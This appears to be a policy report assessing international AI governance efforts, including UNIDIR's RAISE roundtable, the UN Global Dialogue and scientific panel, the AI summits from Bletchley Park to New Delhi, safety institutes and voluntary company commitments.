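UNIDIR, founded in 1980, is part of the UN but independent of its Secretariat. It launched the RAISE roundtable with Microsoft in March 2024, at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy. According to UNIDIR, most participants came from industry and research, and a few government representatives attended because the REAIM summit in Seoul was approaching.

UNIDIR names 26 members of the roundtable. One works for the Dutch foreign ministry, and two work for the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore. Others come from two Chinese research institutions, Russia's Diplomatic Academy, the ICRC, the UN human rights office, Microsoft, Hitachi America and some smaller technology firms. Nobody on the list works for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Unless some unlisted members do, the roundtable lacks first-hand knowledge of many of the most capable models.

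Members speak for themselves, so a Russian academic can take part without the Russian government endorsing anything. That makes it easier to include people from rival countries, but it also means most members cannot make promises for the people who command armies or run companies.

Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) documents a one-hour public session at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR moderated the session and first polled the audience on what AI and international security meant to them. The answers ranged from censorship and facial recognition at borders to autonomous weapons. Three members of the roundtable then gave short talks, and the audience asked questions.

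Alexi Drew of the ICRC gave the most practical talk. She wanted developers to build the requirements of humanitarian law into a system from the start, testers to then check that it works where an army will use it, and users to learn its limits before relying on it. An Indonesian naval officer, Bagus Jatmiko, worried that a model might give commanders under pressure the answers they wanted to hear. An Egyptian supreme court judge asked who is responsible when foreign companies control the technology and people in developing countries suffer the harm.

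The speakers agreed that governments, companies, civil society and individuals all share responsibility. This did not answer the judge's question, because a victim still needs to know whom to hold to account. The session gave the audience useful warnings, but agreement on a claim so general that hardly anyone would dispute it is weak evidence of shared understanding.

UNIDIR also holds closed sessions. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office met company representatives under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to UNIDIR (2026), they discussed how people could misuse military AI and where testing falls short. Companies may be franker about such problems in private, though their competitors are still in the room. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether anyone learned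 something new.

### From six priorities to guidelines for industry

The Bellagio meeting settled on six priorities for military AI:

1. Building a knowledge base.
2. Building trust.
3. The human element in the use of AI.
4. Data practices.
5. Managing a system throughout its life cycle.
6. Dealing with AI's potential to destabilise.

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), a brief meant to support the Seoul summit, presented these priorities. UNIDIR and Microsoft then hosted a session on them at the summit. The priorities' influence is hard to trace because they are topics for discussion rather than proposals, and any later text on military AI would probably mention data or human control anyway.

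The best candidate for such influence is General Assembly resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*. It covers the technology's "whole life cycle", from before design to decommissioning, and underlines the importance of a multi-stakeholder approach. Its two sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, help to fund the UNIDIR programme behind the roundtable, and a Dutch official is a member, so the roundtable's ideas could easily have reached them. But the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons had already asked governments to consider human responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle, so the phrase would probably have been in the resolution without RAISE.

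UNIDIR has more direct ways to influence governments than the dialogue it convenes. It advised all three REAIM hosts and sent the Secretary-General its own views on military AI under resolution 79/239. This advice may well have mattered, but that would show UNIDIR's influence as a respected research institute rather than the influence of the dialogue.

The two Global Conferences on AI, Security and Ethics brought in a much larger audience. UNIDIR held the first on 27 and 28 March 2025, in Geneva and online, shortly before the deadline for governments and others to submit their views under the resolution. Gosia Loy, the institute's co-deputy head, argued at the conference that defence policymakers need the technology community "from the outset" when they design rules, according to UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025).

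The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, began the day after the UN's three-day exchange on military AI. Diplomats who had come for the exchange could stay and question engineers, which helps countries with few specialists. The programme included technical sessions, demonstrations and posters, and UNIDIR held webinars beforehand. It also published three reports on the lessons of 2025 so that the second conference could build on the first, as its *Benchmark I* explains.

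UNIDIR (2026) calls the first conference a channel for input into international, regional and national initiatives, but does not name a proposal that a government took from it. Comparing states' submissions to the Secretary-General with what their delegates heard in March 2025 could reveal such proposals. Without that comparison, the only evidence for the claim is the conference's good timing.

The most concrete result is a set of voluntary guidelines, the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, which UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched at A Coruña. Their collaborators included Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. All three, like the human rights office, have people on the roundtable's public list. UNIDIR does not credit RAISE with the guidelines, but this overlap suggests contacts made at the roundtable helped.

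The REAIM texts contain no commitments by companies, and the guidelines could fill that gap. A defence ministry could, for example, require its suppliers to follow them. But UNIDIR says that collaboration on the guidelines "does not imply endorsement", and it was still looking for companies to help develop them when it announced the launch. By June 2026 it had reported collaborators, but no company that had adopted the guidelines as its own policy.

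### Microsoft's several roles

Microsoft helped launch the roundtable, has two of its 26 listed members, co-hosted the session in Seoul and collaborated on the industry guidelines. It also helps fund the UNIDIR programme that does this work. In 2024 the programme's other funders were eight governments. A year later, UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2025) listed seven, no longer including Britain. Microsoft was the only company on either list.

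The main risk is that a supplier's presence narrows the agenda, even if every report is accurate. Most of the six priorities concern how to build and run military AI well. None directly addresses whether companies should refuse to supply some systems, as Privacy International demanded at the UN exchange in June 2026. Such an agenda suits Microsoft, but also governments that want to buy military AI, several of which fund the programme.

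UNIDIR has some safeguards. It discloses its funders, its own staff lead the discussions, and the members include the ICRC and the human rights office, which have no products to sell. The rule that taking part implies no position protects members from having other people's views attributed to them, but it does little to stop a partner from influencing which questions come up. It is also harder to judge whether the group is balanced because some members are not listed.

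Another member, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, raised the roundtable's funding difficulties at the 2025 session. These difficulties make the problem worse, because a forum that is short of money finds it harder to disappoint a rich partner.

### What the Global Dialogue may discuss

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future, world leaders agreed to start a Global Dialogue. The General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) describes the Dialogue as a platform where governments and "all relevant stakeholders" discuss cooperation and share lessons. It meets once a year for up to two days. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed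 country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

The resolution excludes military uses of AI, and the exclusion grew stricter during the negotiations. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only described the Global Digital Compact as covering the non-military domain. In the third draft, the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. That wording might still have let a chair put the subject on the agenda. The fourth draft, of 17 July 2025, applied the exclusion to the Dialogue's activities as well, and the Assembly adopted this wording.

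Resolution 79/239 has the opposite limit, covering only military AI. The UN has therefore divided the subject into military and civilian uses, although the same model can serve both. A system that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its records or help an army break into a power grid. Guterres ignored the division when he opened the Dialogue. The UNOG Newsroom's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that he spoke of "killer robots" and of chips designed for civilian use that end up on the battlefield.

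The Dialogue can still cover many dangers, including cyberattacks by criminals, AI help with making biological weapons and the failure of systems that people depend on. These fall under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the first of the seven topics in the resolution. The other topics include capacity-building, human rights, human oversight and open-source software.

### The scientific panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give governments a common body of evidence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. IT-Online reports that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

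The panel released a preliminary report a week before the Dialogue. It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe these findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They add that the panel's chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

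The resolution requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive", so the chairs had little choice. The restriction probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but it also lets a government praise the report without saying what it would do about the lag in safeguards.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a meeting of AI policy specialists held two weeks after the Dialogue. Some of them thought the report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. If so, the panel has contributed to shared understanding, which is the most one could expect of it. But the specialists were anonymous, and governments relying on the panel's findings in their own papers would be better evidence.

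### What governments and others wanted

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The Co-Chairs' summary gives lower figures, with over 3,000 participants from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. By either count, attendance was far broader than at any REAIM summit, and over 60 ministers took part.

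The United States also attended, though it had stayed away from the UN exchange on military AI three weeks earlier. It sent a White House adviser rather than a minister, and she stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. This was modest participation for a country with three quarters of the leading computing power, but it kept the world's largest AI power in the discussion.

The consultations before the meeting may have been more informative than the meeting, because they showed that governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first.

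On the consultation form, which appears in the Global Digital Rights Coalition's submission (2026), respondents could choose up to four of the resolution's seven topics as priorities. The ranking therefore presumably shows how often each group chose a topic, not how strongly anyone felt about it. The respondents also chose to take part, so they do not represent public opinion.

"Safety" also meant different things to different people, so someone worried about AI-designed viruses and someone worried about deepfakes could both have chosen it. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted the Dialogue to "move beyond a narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and deal with harms that people already suffer, such as the exploitation of data-labeling workers and gender-based violence carried out with technology.

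Still, the difference shows why it matters who takes part. Capacity-building would have looked like the world's first concern if the UN had asked only governments, and safety would have if it had asked only companies, researchers and campaigners. Even a forum that includes every country can miss the priorities of people outside government.

The two priorities can also support each other, because a country without engineers cannot test the models it buys. Richer states could offer to pay for testing laboratories in return for support for common safety tests, but there is no sign yet that any have made such an offer.

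Groups outside government also have less say in what follows. They could apply to chair thematic discussions jointly with states, but Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that they participate "to a more limited extent" than states. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that participants at a civil society meeting after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how the organisers shape the agenda and use submissions.

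### How much common ground there was

The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. It is their own account, and governments did not negotiate or endorse it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

1. AI has great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
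2. Countries remain divided by differences in computing power, data, skills and institutions, so they need investment and cooperation.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of the four areas deals specifically with dangerous failures or misuse of advanced models, even though most groups outside government had put safety first. The first two are close to what governments had ranked highest. This fits the critics' suspicion that organisers consult widely and then follow governments' priorities, although the Co-Chairs may have found less agreement on safety.

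In their October article for EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns found even less common ground in the participants' statements and concluded that a human rights approach divides governments. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. But the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be based on international human rights law.

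However, silence is weaker evidence than open disagreement, because speakers had little time and left things out. Japan, for example, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is largely about human rights, in February 2025, so it can hardly oppose the idea. Still, the article gives good reason to doubt that the third "convergence" is much more than wording that nobody objected to.

The article found that the statements contained very little about where governments could work to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. This is partly because the mandate excludes military AI. But governments also had little to propose on cyberattacks or biological weapons, which they were free to discuss.

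The authors thought commitments were possible on only one recurring theme, universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. Access fits the UN's work on development, and every government can support it, but its effect on risk is less clear. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticises the assumption that more access is always good, and asks who profits from the spread of a "brittle and risky" technology. Access could make countries safer if it comes with the skills to test and refuse a product, but without those skills it would mainly give them more AI.

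### Connecting other forums

According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, the organisers see the Dialogue as a universal forum that links existing initiatives, though López also promised tangible outcomes. Linking initiatives is their answer to complaints about the lack of results, and the programme accordingly ended with a plenary called "Dialogue of Dialogues". EJIL: Talk! likewise describes the Dialogue as a place where governments can compare regulatory approaches and, where appropriate, make them work together.

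There are many separate efforts to connect. The G7, the OECD, the AI summits and regional bodies have their own texts, which most countries had no part in writing. The UN's own work is scattered too. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing day, a UNESCO official counts 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities and only 87 initiatives that involve more than one entity. She and two colleagues presented a catalogue of UN projects and fellowships, whose organisers will report back to the Dialogue.

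The catalogue should save a small ministry some searching, but the Dialogue did not create it. The task of mapping these programmes came from a separate UN review of digital policy, and the UN had unveiled the catalogue the previous December. The Dialogue gave the project an audience and a place to report.

A universal forum also has trouble going beyond coordination. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement harder. The problem is milder than in forums that require consensus, because no state could veto the Co-Chairs' summary. But Co-Chairs who want every government to come back still have reason to leave out anything a government would resent.

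The organisers' defence is reasonable for a first meeting. It will become less convincing if the forums that the Dialogue is supposed to connect carry on as before. A good test would be whether the G7 and a group of developing countries, for example, adopt the same form for reporting AI incidents after comparing their methods at the UN.

### What to look for by May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Co-Chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have a harder task than their predecessors because, under Resolution 79/325, they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027, it may decide whether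 the Dialogue continues.

| Step | RAISE so far | Global Dialogue so far | Evidence of further progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Specialists from rival powers; no listed member from several leading AI developers | 163 delegations; the United States below ministerial level | Leading developers join RAISE; major powers send more senior officials to New York |
| Shared understanding | Six topics agreed among members | Broad agreement on access and capacity; little on security | Rival governments use the panel's findings or a RAISE definition in their own papers |
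| Agreed text | None between states; voluntary industry guidelines | None; a summary by the Co-Chairs | "Common understandings" that name specific dangers and measures against them |
| Adopted policy | None documented | None documented | A company policy or defence contract based on the guidelines; a new capacity programme with money and a deadline |
| Changed conduct | None documented | None documented | A supplier withdraws or changes a product because of the guidelines |

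The content of the Dialogue's common understandings will matter more than whether governments reach them. An agreed text that repeats the four areas of convergence would add almost nothing to the 2026 summary. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn’t Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* proposes a permanent group on catastrophic and frontier risks, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments. Setting up even a small version would take governments beyond discussion on the subject that most other groups ranked first. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, wants finance and measurable progress on capacity-building, and it would be just as easy to check whether governments had delivered these.

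The REAIM summit in Nairobi in April will be an earlier test of the roundtable, because Kenya's defence ministry has a member in RAISE. If governments there agree to ask their suppliers to follow the industry guidelines, it will be unusually easy to trace how a private discussion led to a public policy.

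## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Unlike the UN Dialogue, which was open to every country from the start, the AI summits began in November 2023 with a short guest list and one subject, the dangers of frontier AI. Both the guest list and the agenda later widened. About 118 countries took part in the February 2026 summit, where most of the announcements concerned investment and access to AI. There is better evidence of changes in government policy for the summits than for REAIM or the UN Dialogue, because governments founded institutes to test AI models and commissioned a scientific report that is still published. But most of this evidence dates from the first two summits.

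### Who came and what they signed

| Summit | Countries taking part | Main text for governments | Endorsements | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | All participants | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The same | Leaders' declaration; ministers' statement on severe risks | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China (ministers' statement) |
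| Paris, February 2025 | More than 90 expected | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | Britain, United States |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 | Declaration on the impact of AI | 88 at the close, up to 91 later | None among the leading AI powers |

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists the guests whom the British government invited to Bletchley Park. The list was short but not limited to rich countries, and included Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as well as the United States and China. All the guests endorsed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed with several AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

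South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and invited the same countries. The leaders' declaration now called for AI that was innovative and inclusive as well as safe. Ministers went further on safety than they had at Bletchley. They promised to work towards shared thresholds for when a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards from its developer, and to discuss proposals before the next summit. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, and its reasons are unclear. Sixteen companies signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

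France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and added tracks on topics such as culture and the future of work. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Natorski, relying on a press account, writes that the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement because of the words "inclusive and sustainable". If both governments meant what they said, that explanation fits the United States better than Britain. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and complained of "hand-wringing about safety". A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

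The United States and the United Kingdom, which had declined to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, both signed in New Delhi, as did China and Russia, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Two international organisations also signed, bringing the total to 88. Other counts are higher, presumably because some signed late. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), published a few days later, gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations. Based on the attendance figure in Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026), roughly a quarter of the countries that took part had not signed when the summit closed.

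The United States supported the declaration but still opposed global rules on AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the same summit. He encouraged other countries to build on American technology instead. He had little to object to in the declaration, which is non-binding and respects national sovereignty. It is a shallow agreement in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, which helps to explain how governments that disagree about much else could all endorse it.

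The wording of the New Delhi declaration also shows how far the summits' focus had shifted. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all. One of its seven pillars deals with secure and trustworthy AI, but Hindustan Times judged that the declaration put who gets to take part in AI first. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports that critics found it too generic to protect the public. The summit's voluntary initiative most directly related to safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices.

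India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. That timetable looks optimistic, because the two largest pledges run much longer: $110 billion from Reliance Industries over seven years and $100 billion from Adani Group by 2035. Some policymakers told Nolan that the Paris summit had begun the shift from governance to commerce, and that New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

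### The safety institutes

Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with inspiring governments to found AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The dates support a weaker claim for the first two institutes. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, about six weeks before Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. In late October he said the taskforce would become a permanent institute, which he launched at the summit. Henry de Zoete, one of the paper's main authors, led the work on both the summit and the institute as Sunak's adviser. The two were products of the same policy, so the summit can hardly have caused the institute, though it gave officials a deadline.

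The American case is similar. President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to develop guidelines for testing AI two days before Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in a speech in London. The order shows that the administration already had its own plans, and the timing of Harris's speech suggests that it did not want to leave the subject to its British hosts. The summit probably hastened the announcement, and perhaps the decision to create a separate body.

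The institutes that followed are better evidence of influence. Japan opened one in February 2024, and South Korea announced one at its own summit and opened it that November. Both used the British institute's name and took on similar work. Nearly all the governments that have founded such an institute had been at Bletchley Park. The meeting may have persuaded them, but Britain had mostly invited countries with a strong interest in AI, and many of these might have set up a testing body anyway. Without Bletchley, those institutes would probably have come later and had less in common.

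The network that links the institutes is the clearest case of a summit creating something new. The leaders at Seoul signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its membership differed from what observers had expected. Two months before the meeting, Belfield (2024) counted Germany and Italy as members in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The later list in Velasco and colleagues omits both and includes Kenya. China is on neither list. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, countries outside it might feel excluded and lose interest.

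Members have run several joint testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model for general knowledge, performance in several languages and answers that departed from a given text. The second focused on languages, and the third on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises were meant more to help members learn to test models in the same way than to judge a particular model. Common methods matter because a safety result from Singapore is of little use in London if a small difference in method would have changed it.

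The institutes' joint tests were useful technical work, but they did not decide whether a company could release a model. Anyone could already download Llama 3.1 when the institutes tested it together. There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying or changing a model because of a joint test. Individual institutes have had more access, as with OpenAI's o1 models.

In 2024 Belfield hoped the network and the summits would be first steps towards an international agency that would check national rules on frontier AI, somewhat as nuclear inspectors check power plants. Under those rules, developers would report very large training runs to governments and submit the models for independent tests. The plan depended on countries having such rules, and the United States lost much of its own when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

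Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name.

After the British and American institutes were renamed, their testing survived better than the cooperation it was meant to support. The British government said its institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would leave freedom of speech alone. That focus is close to the original subject of Bletchley Park and fits the reason Britain gave for not signing in Paris. The American centre also continued to test models for threats to national security. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task that makes it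 a less promising partner for governments that want common rules.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park, governments also commissioned a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI under Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Velasco and colleagues write that 75 experts oversee the review and that 30 countries, the UN and the EU support it. Researchers had already proposed similar reviews, usually modelled on the UN's climate panel, but no government had organised one, so there is a strong case that the summit caused this one.

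The International AI Safety Report followed the timetable of the later summits. An interim version appeared a few days before Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition less than two weeks before Paris, and the second about two weeks before New Delhi. Without these deadlines the report might have taken much longer, as the work of scientific panels often does. The timing also gave delegates a recent account of a field in which two-year-old evidence can be useless.

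It is harder to tell whether the report has changed how governments think. One small sign comes from a panel at a UN technology meeting in Geneva in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, drew on the report to divide the dangers of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions, loss of control and harm to society as a whole. So Chinese and Western specialists can discuss the same list of risks. But this is limited evidence of shared understanding between states, because Tse does not speak for the Chinese government and one of his colleagues helps write the report.

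Political support for the report has also weakened. Bengio said that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the previous one. The report can continue without US support, but its findings will have less influence in the country where most leading developers are based.

### Whether each meeting built on the last

Velasco and colleagues offer the most developed argument that the summits themselves drove action. They think the series succeeded because it dealt with a subject that other forums neglected, met regularly without a formal organisation and attracted heads of government. Regular meetings mattered because each one created a deadline. At Seoul, for example, companies promised to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. According to the paper, high-level attention also encouraged companies to prioritise safety more, and the meetings strengthened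 safety teams within the companies.

This is a plausible account of how a meeting without legal powers can affect behaviour. It resembles Game A, in which a developer becomes more willing to show restraint once it expects others to do the same. But the paper is a policy briefing, and it does not compare what happened with what governments and companies would have done otherwise. De Zoete, who co-wrote it, was also a lead British negotiator for Seoul, and two other co-authors were on Google DeepMind's policy staff. They had inside knowledge, but they were partly assessing their own work. The paper reached a wider audience in January 2026 but was written before the Paris summit, so its favourable verdict covers only Bletchley and Seoul.

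The promised risk thresholds are a good test of the argument, because ministers at Seoul had set themselves a task and a deadline. The Paris statement contained none. At the Geneva panel five months later, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University was still calling for research to establish red lines and thresholds. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, saw growing agreement that biological risks, advanced cyberattacks and AI that conducts its own research need special treatment, but he described the companies' methods as experimental. Digital Watch listed the lack of consensus on "intolerable risks" among the unsolved problems, and the New Delhi declaration did not resolve it.

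So governments missed a deadline they had set for themselves. Agreeing on thresholds is technically difficult, and less than nine months was perhaps too short, but that does not explain why the subject nearly disappeared from the governments' declarations. A more likely reason is that the host controls the agenda, and France had not led the work on thresholds and had other priorities. There was also no permanent staff to remind ministers of their promises.

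Velasco and colleagues warned that later hosts might have less expertise in AI safety and that the summit series could lose its focus. They recommended several changes, and the table compares the main ones with events up to the end of 2026.

| Recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI as the central subject | Paris and New Delhi covered many subjects; safe use is only part of one of the two priorities for the next summit |
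| Form a core group on advanced AI, with a wider track on AI's benefits | No sign of a standing core group |
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Switzerland declared its interest two years ahead, but governments settled the matter 16 months ahead; the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 |
| Have past, present and future hosts plan together | Switzerland is working with India and the United Arab Emirates |
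| Meet every year, with an interim meeting of the core group | The gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, twelve and sixteen |
| Keep a small permanent staff | None announced |

Governments have done best on choosing hosts and coordinating between hosts. This should keep the summits going, but it does not ensure that they deal with frontier AI, the condition Velasco and colleagues considered most important. The growing gaps between summits are also a problem for their argument. If regular deadlines cause action, sixteen months without one should produce less of it, particularly in a field that changes as fast as AI.

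### Focus against inclusion

The larger number of participants may explain the loss of focus. Small groups usually agree on specific measures more easily, and most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate, so they have good reason to care more about affordable computing power. Governments also put capacity-building first in the UN's consultations.

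The order of events does not fit this explanation very well. The agenda had already widened at Seoul, where the participants were the same as at Bletchley Park. The sharpest attack on safety policy in Paris came from the United States, which had taken part since Bletchley Park. At New Delhi, people still discussed safety despite the wider attendance. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" with more urgency than ever, but that none of it reached the official outcome. The hosts' priorities and the change of government in Washington probably did more to weaken the summits' focus on safety than the new participants did.

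Access to AI can also be a security issue. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A hospital or ministry that relies on a foreign model could lose a service it depends on if the supplier or its government cuts off access. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the summit that every such organisation needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". He has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells an alternative to American models, but Bengio, who has no such interest, also advised countries to prepare a "Plan B". Some of the apparent shift from safety to access was therefore a change in which danger the participants feared most.

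The New Delhi declaration did little about that danger either. According to Nolan, it called for fair access but did not address the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few countries and companies. Some had hoped the summit would produce a coalition of middle powers, but it did not. India used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

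Inclusion mainly gave the summits legitimacy. In NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*, Bernard Maissen, the head of Switzerland's communications office, stressed the importance of holding a summit in the Global South for the first time and argued that AI should benefit everyone, not only technologically advanced economies. Nearly ninety governments and organisations can also give a rule more authority than twenty-eight can, but they have not yet agreed on any rule about frontier AI.

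Velasco and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both approaches by proposing a core group to negotiate on advanced AI and a much larger group to discuss its benefits. The division is sensible, because a country without frontier developers can contribute little to negotiations over how those developers test their models, but it can still suffer if the tests fail. The proposed core group has sixteen members, including the EU, but none from Africa or Latin America, whereas five countries from those regions attended the Bletchley Park summit. A better arrangement might reserve some seats for countries affected mainly by models developed elsewhere. The group also leaves out Switzerland, which under the paper's rules could not have hosted the next summit.

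### Geneva in 2027

The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In June 2025 the Swiss government first offered to host it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), and it confirmed the plan in New Delhi. President Guy Parmelin announced there that the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, would be a partner in the preparations, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. In October 2026 he also called India a key partner, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

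The Geneva summit has the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate it. Her experience of running an organisation that rival countries fund together could be useful. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost an estimated 6 million Swiss francs or so, and sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. That is a sensible rule after New Delhi, but outsiders can judge whether it works only if they know who the sponsors are.

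Switzerland also wants to create stable processes for international dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026), which could give the series some of the continuity it lacks. Ambassador Thomas Schneider has said that Geneva will build on the results of all four earlier summits (Schneider, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Those results include the unfinished work on thresholds, but neither of the two official priorities mentions it. Governments and outside groups can still raise it before the summit, because the Swiss Federal Office of Communications invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory consultations (*Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

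## What companies did after pledging at government meetings

Companies also made promises at the AI summits. Outsiders can check these more easily than most of what governments signed, because they can compare a pledge with the company's published documents. Reviewers have done this for three sets of voluntary commitments: those that companies made to the White House from July 2023, an accord on election deepfakes from the Munich Security Conference of February 2024, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul in May 2024. Companies mostly did the easy, visible things they had promised. There is much less evidence that they kept the more demanding promises, and several leading developers have weakened the most demanding one, which was to stop if a model became too dangerous.

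### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

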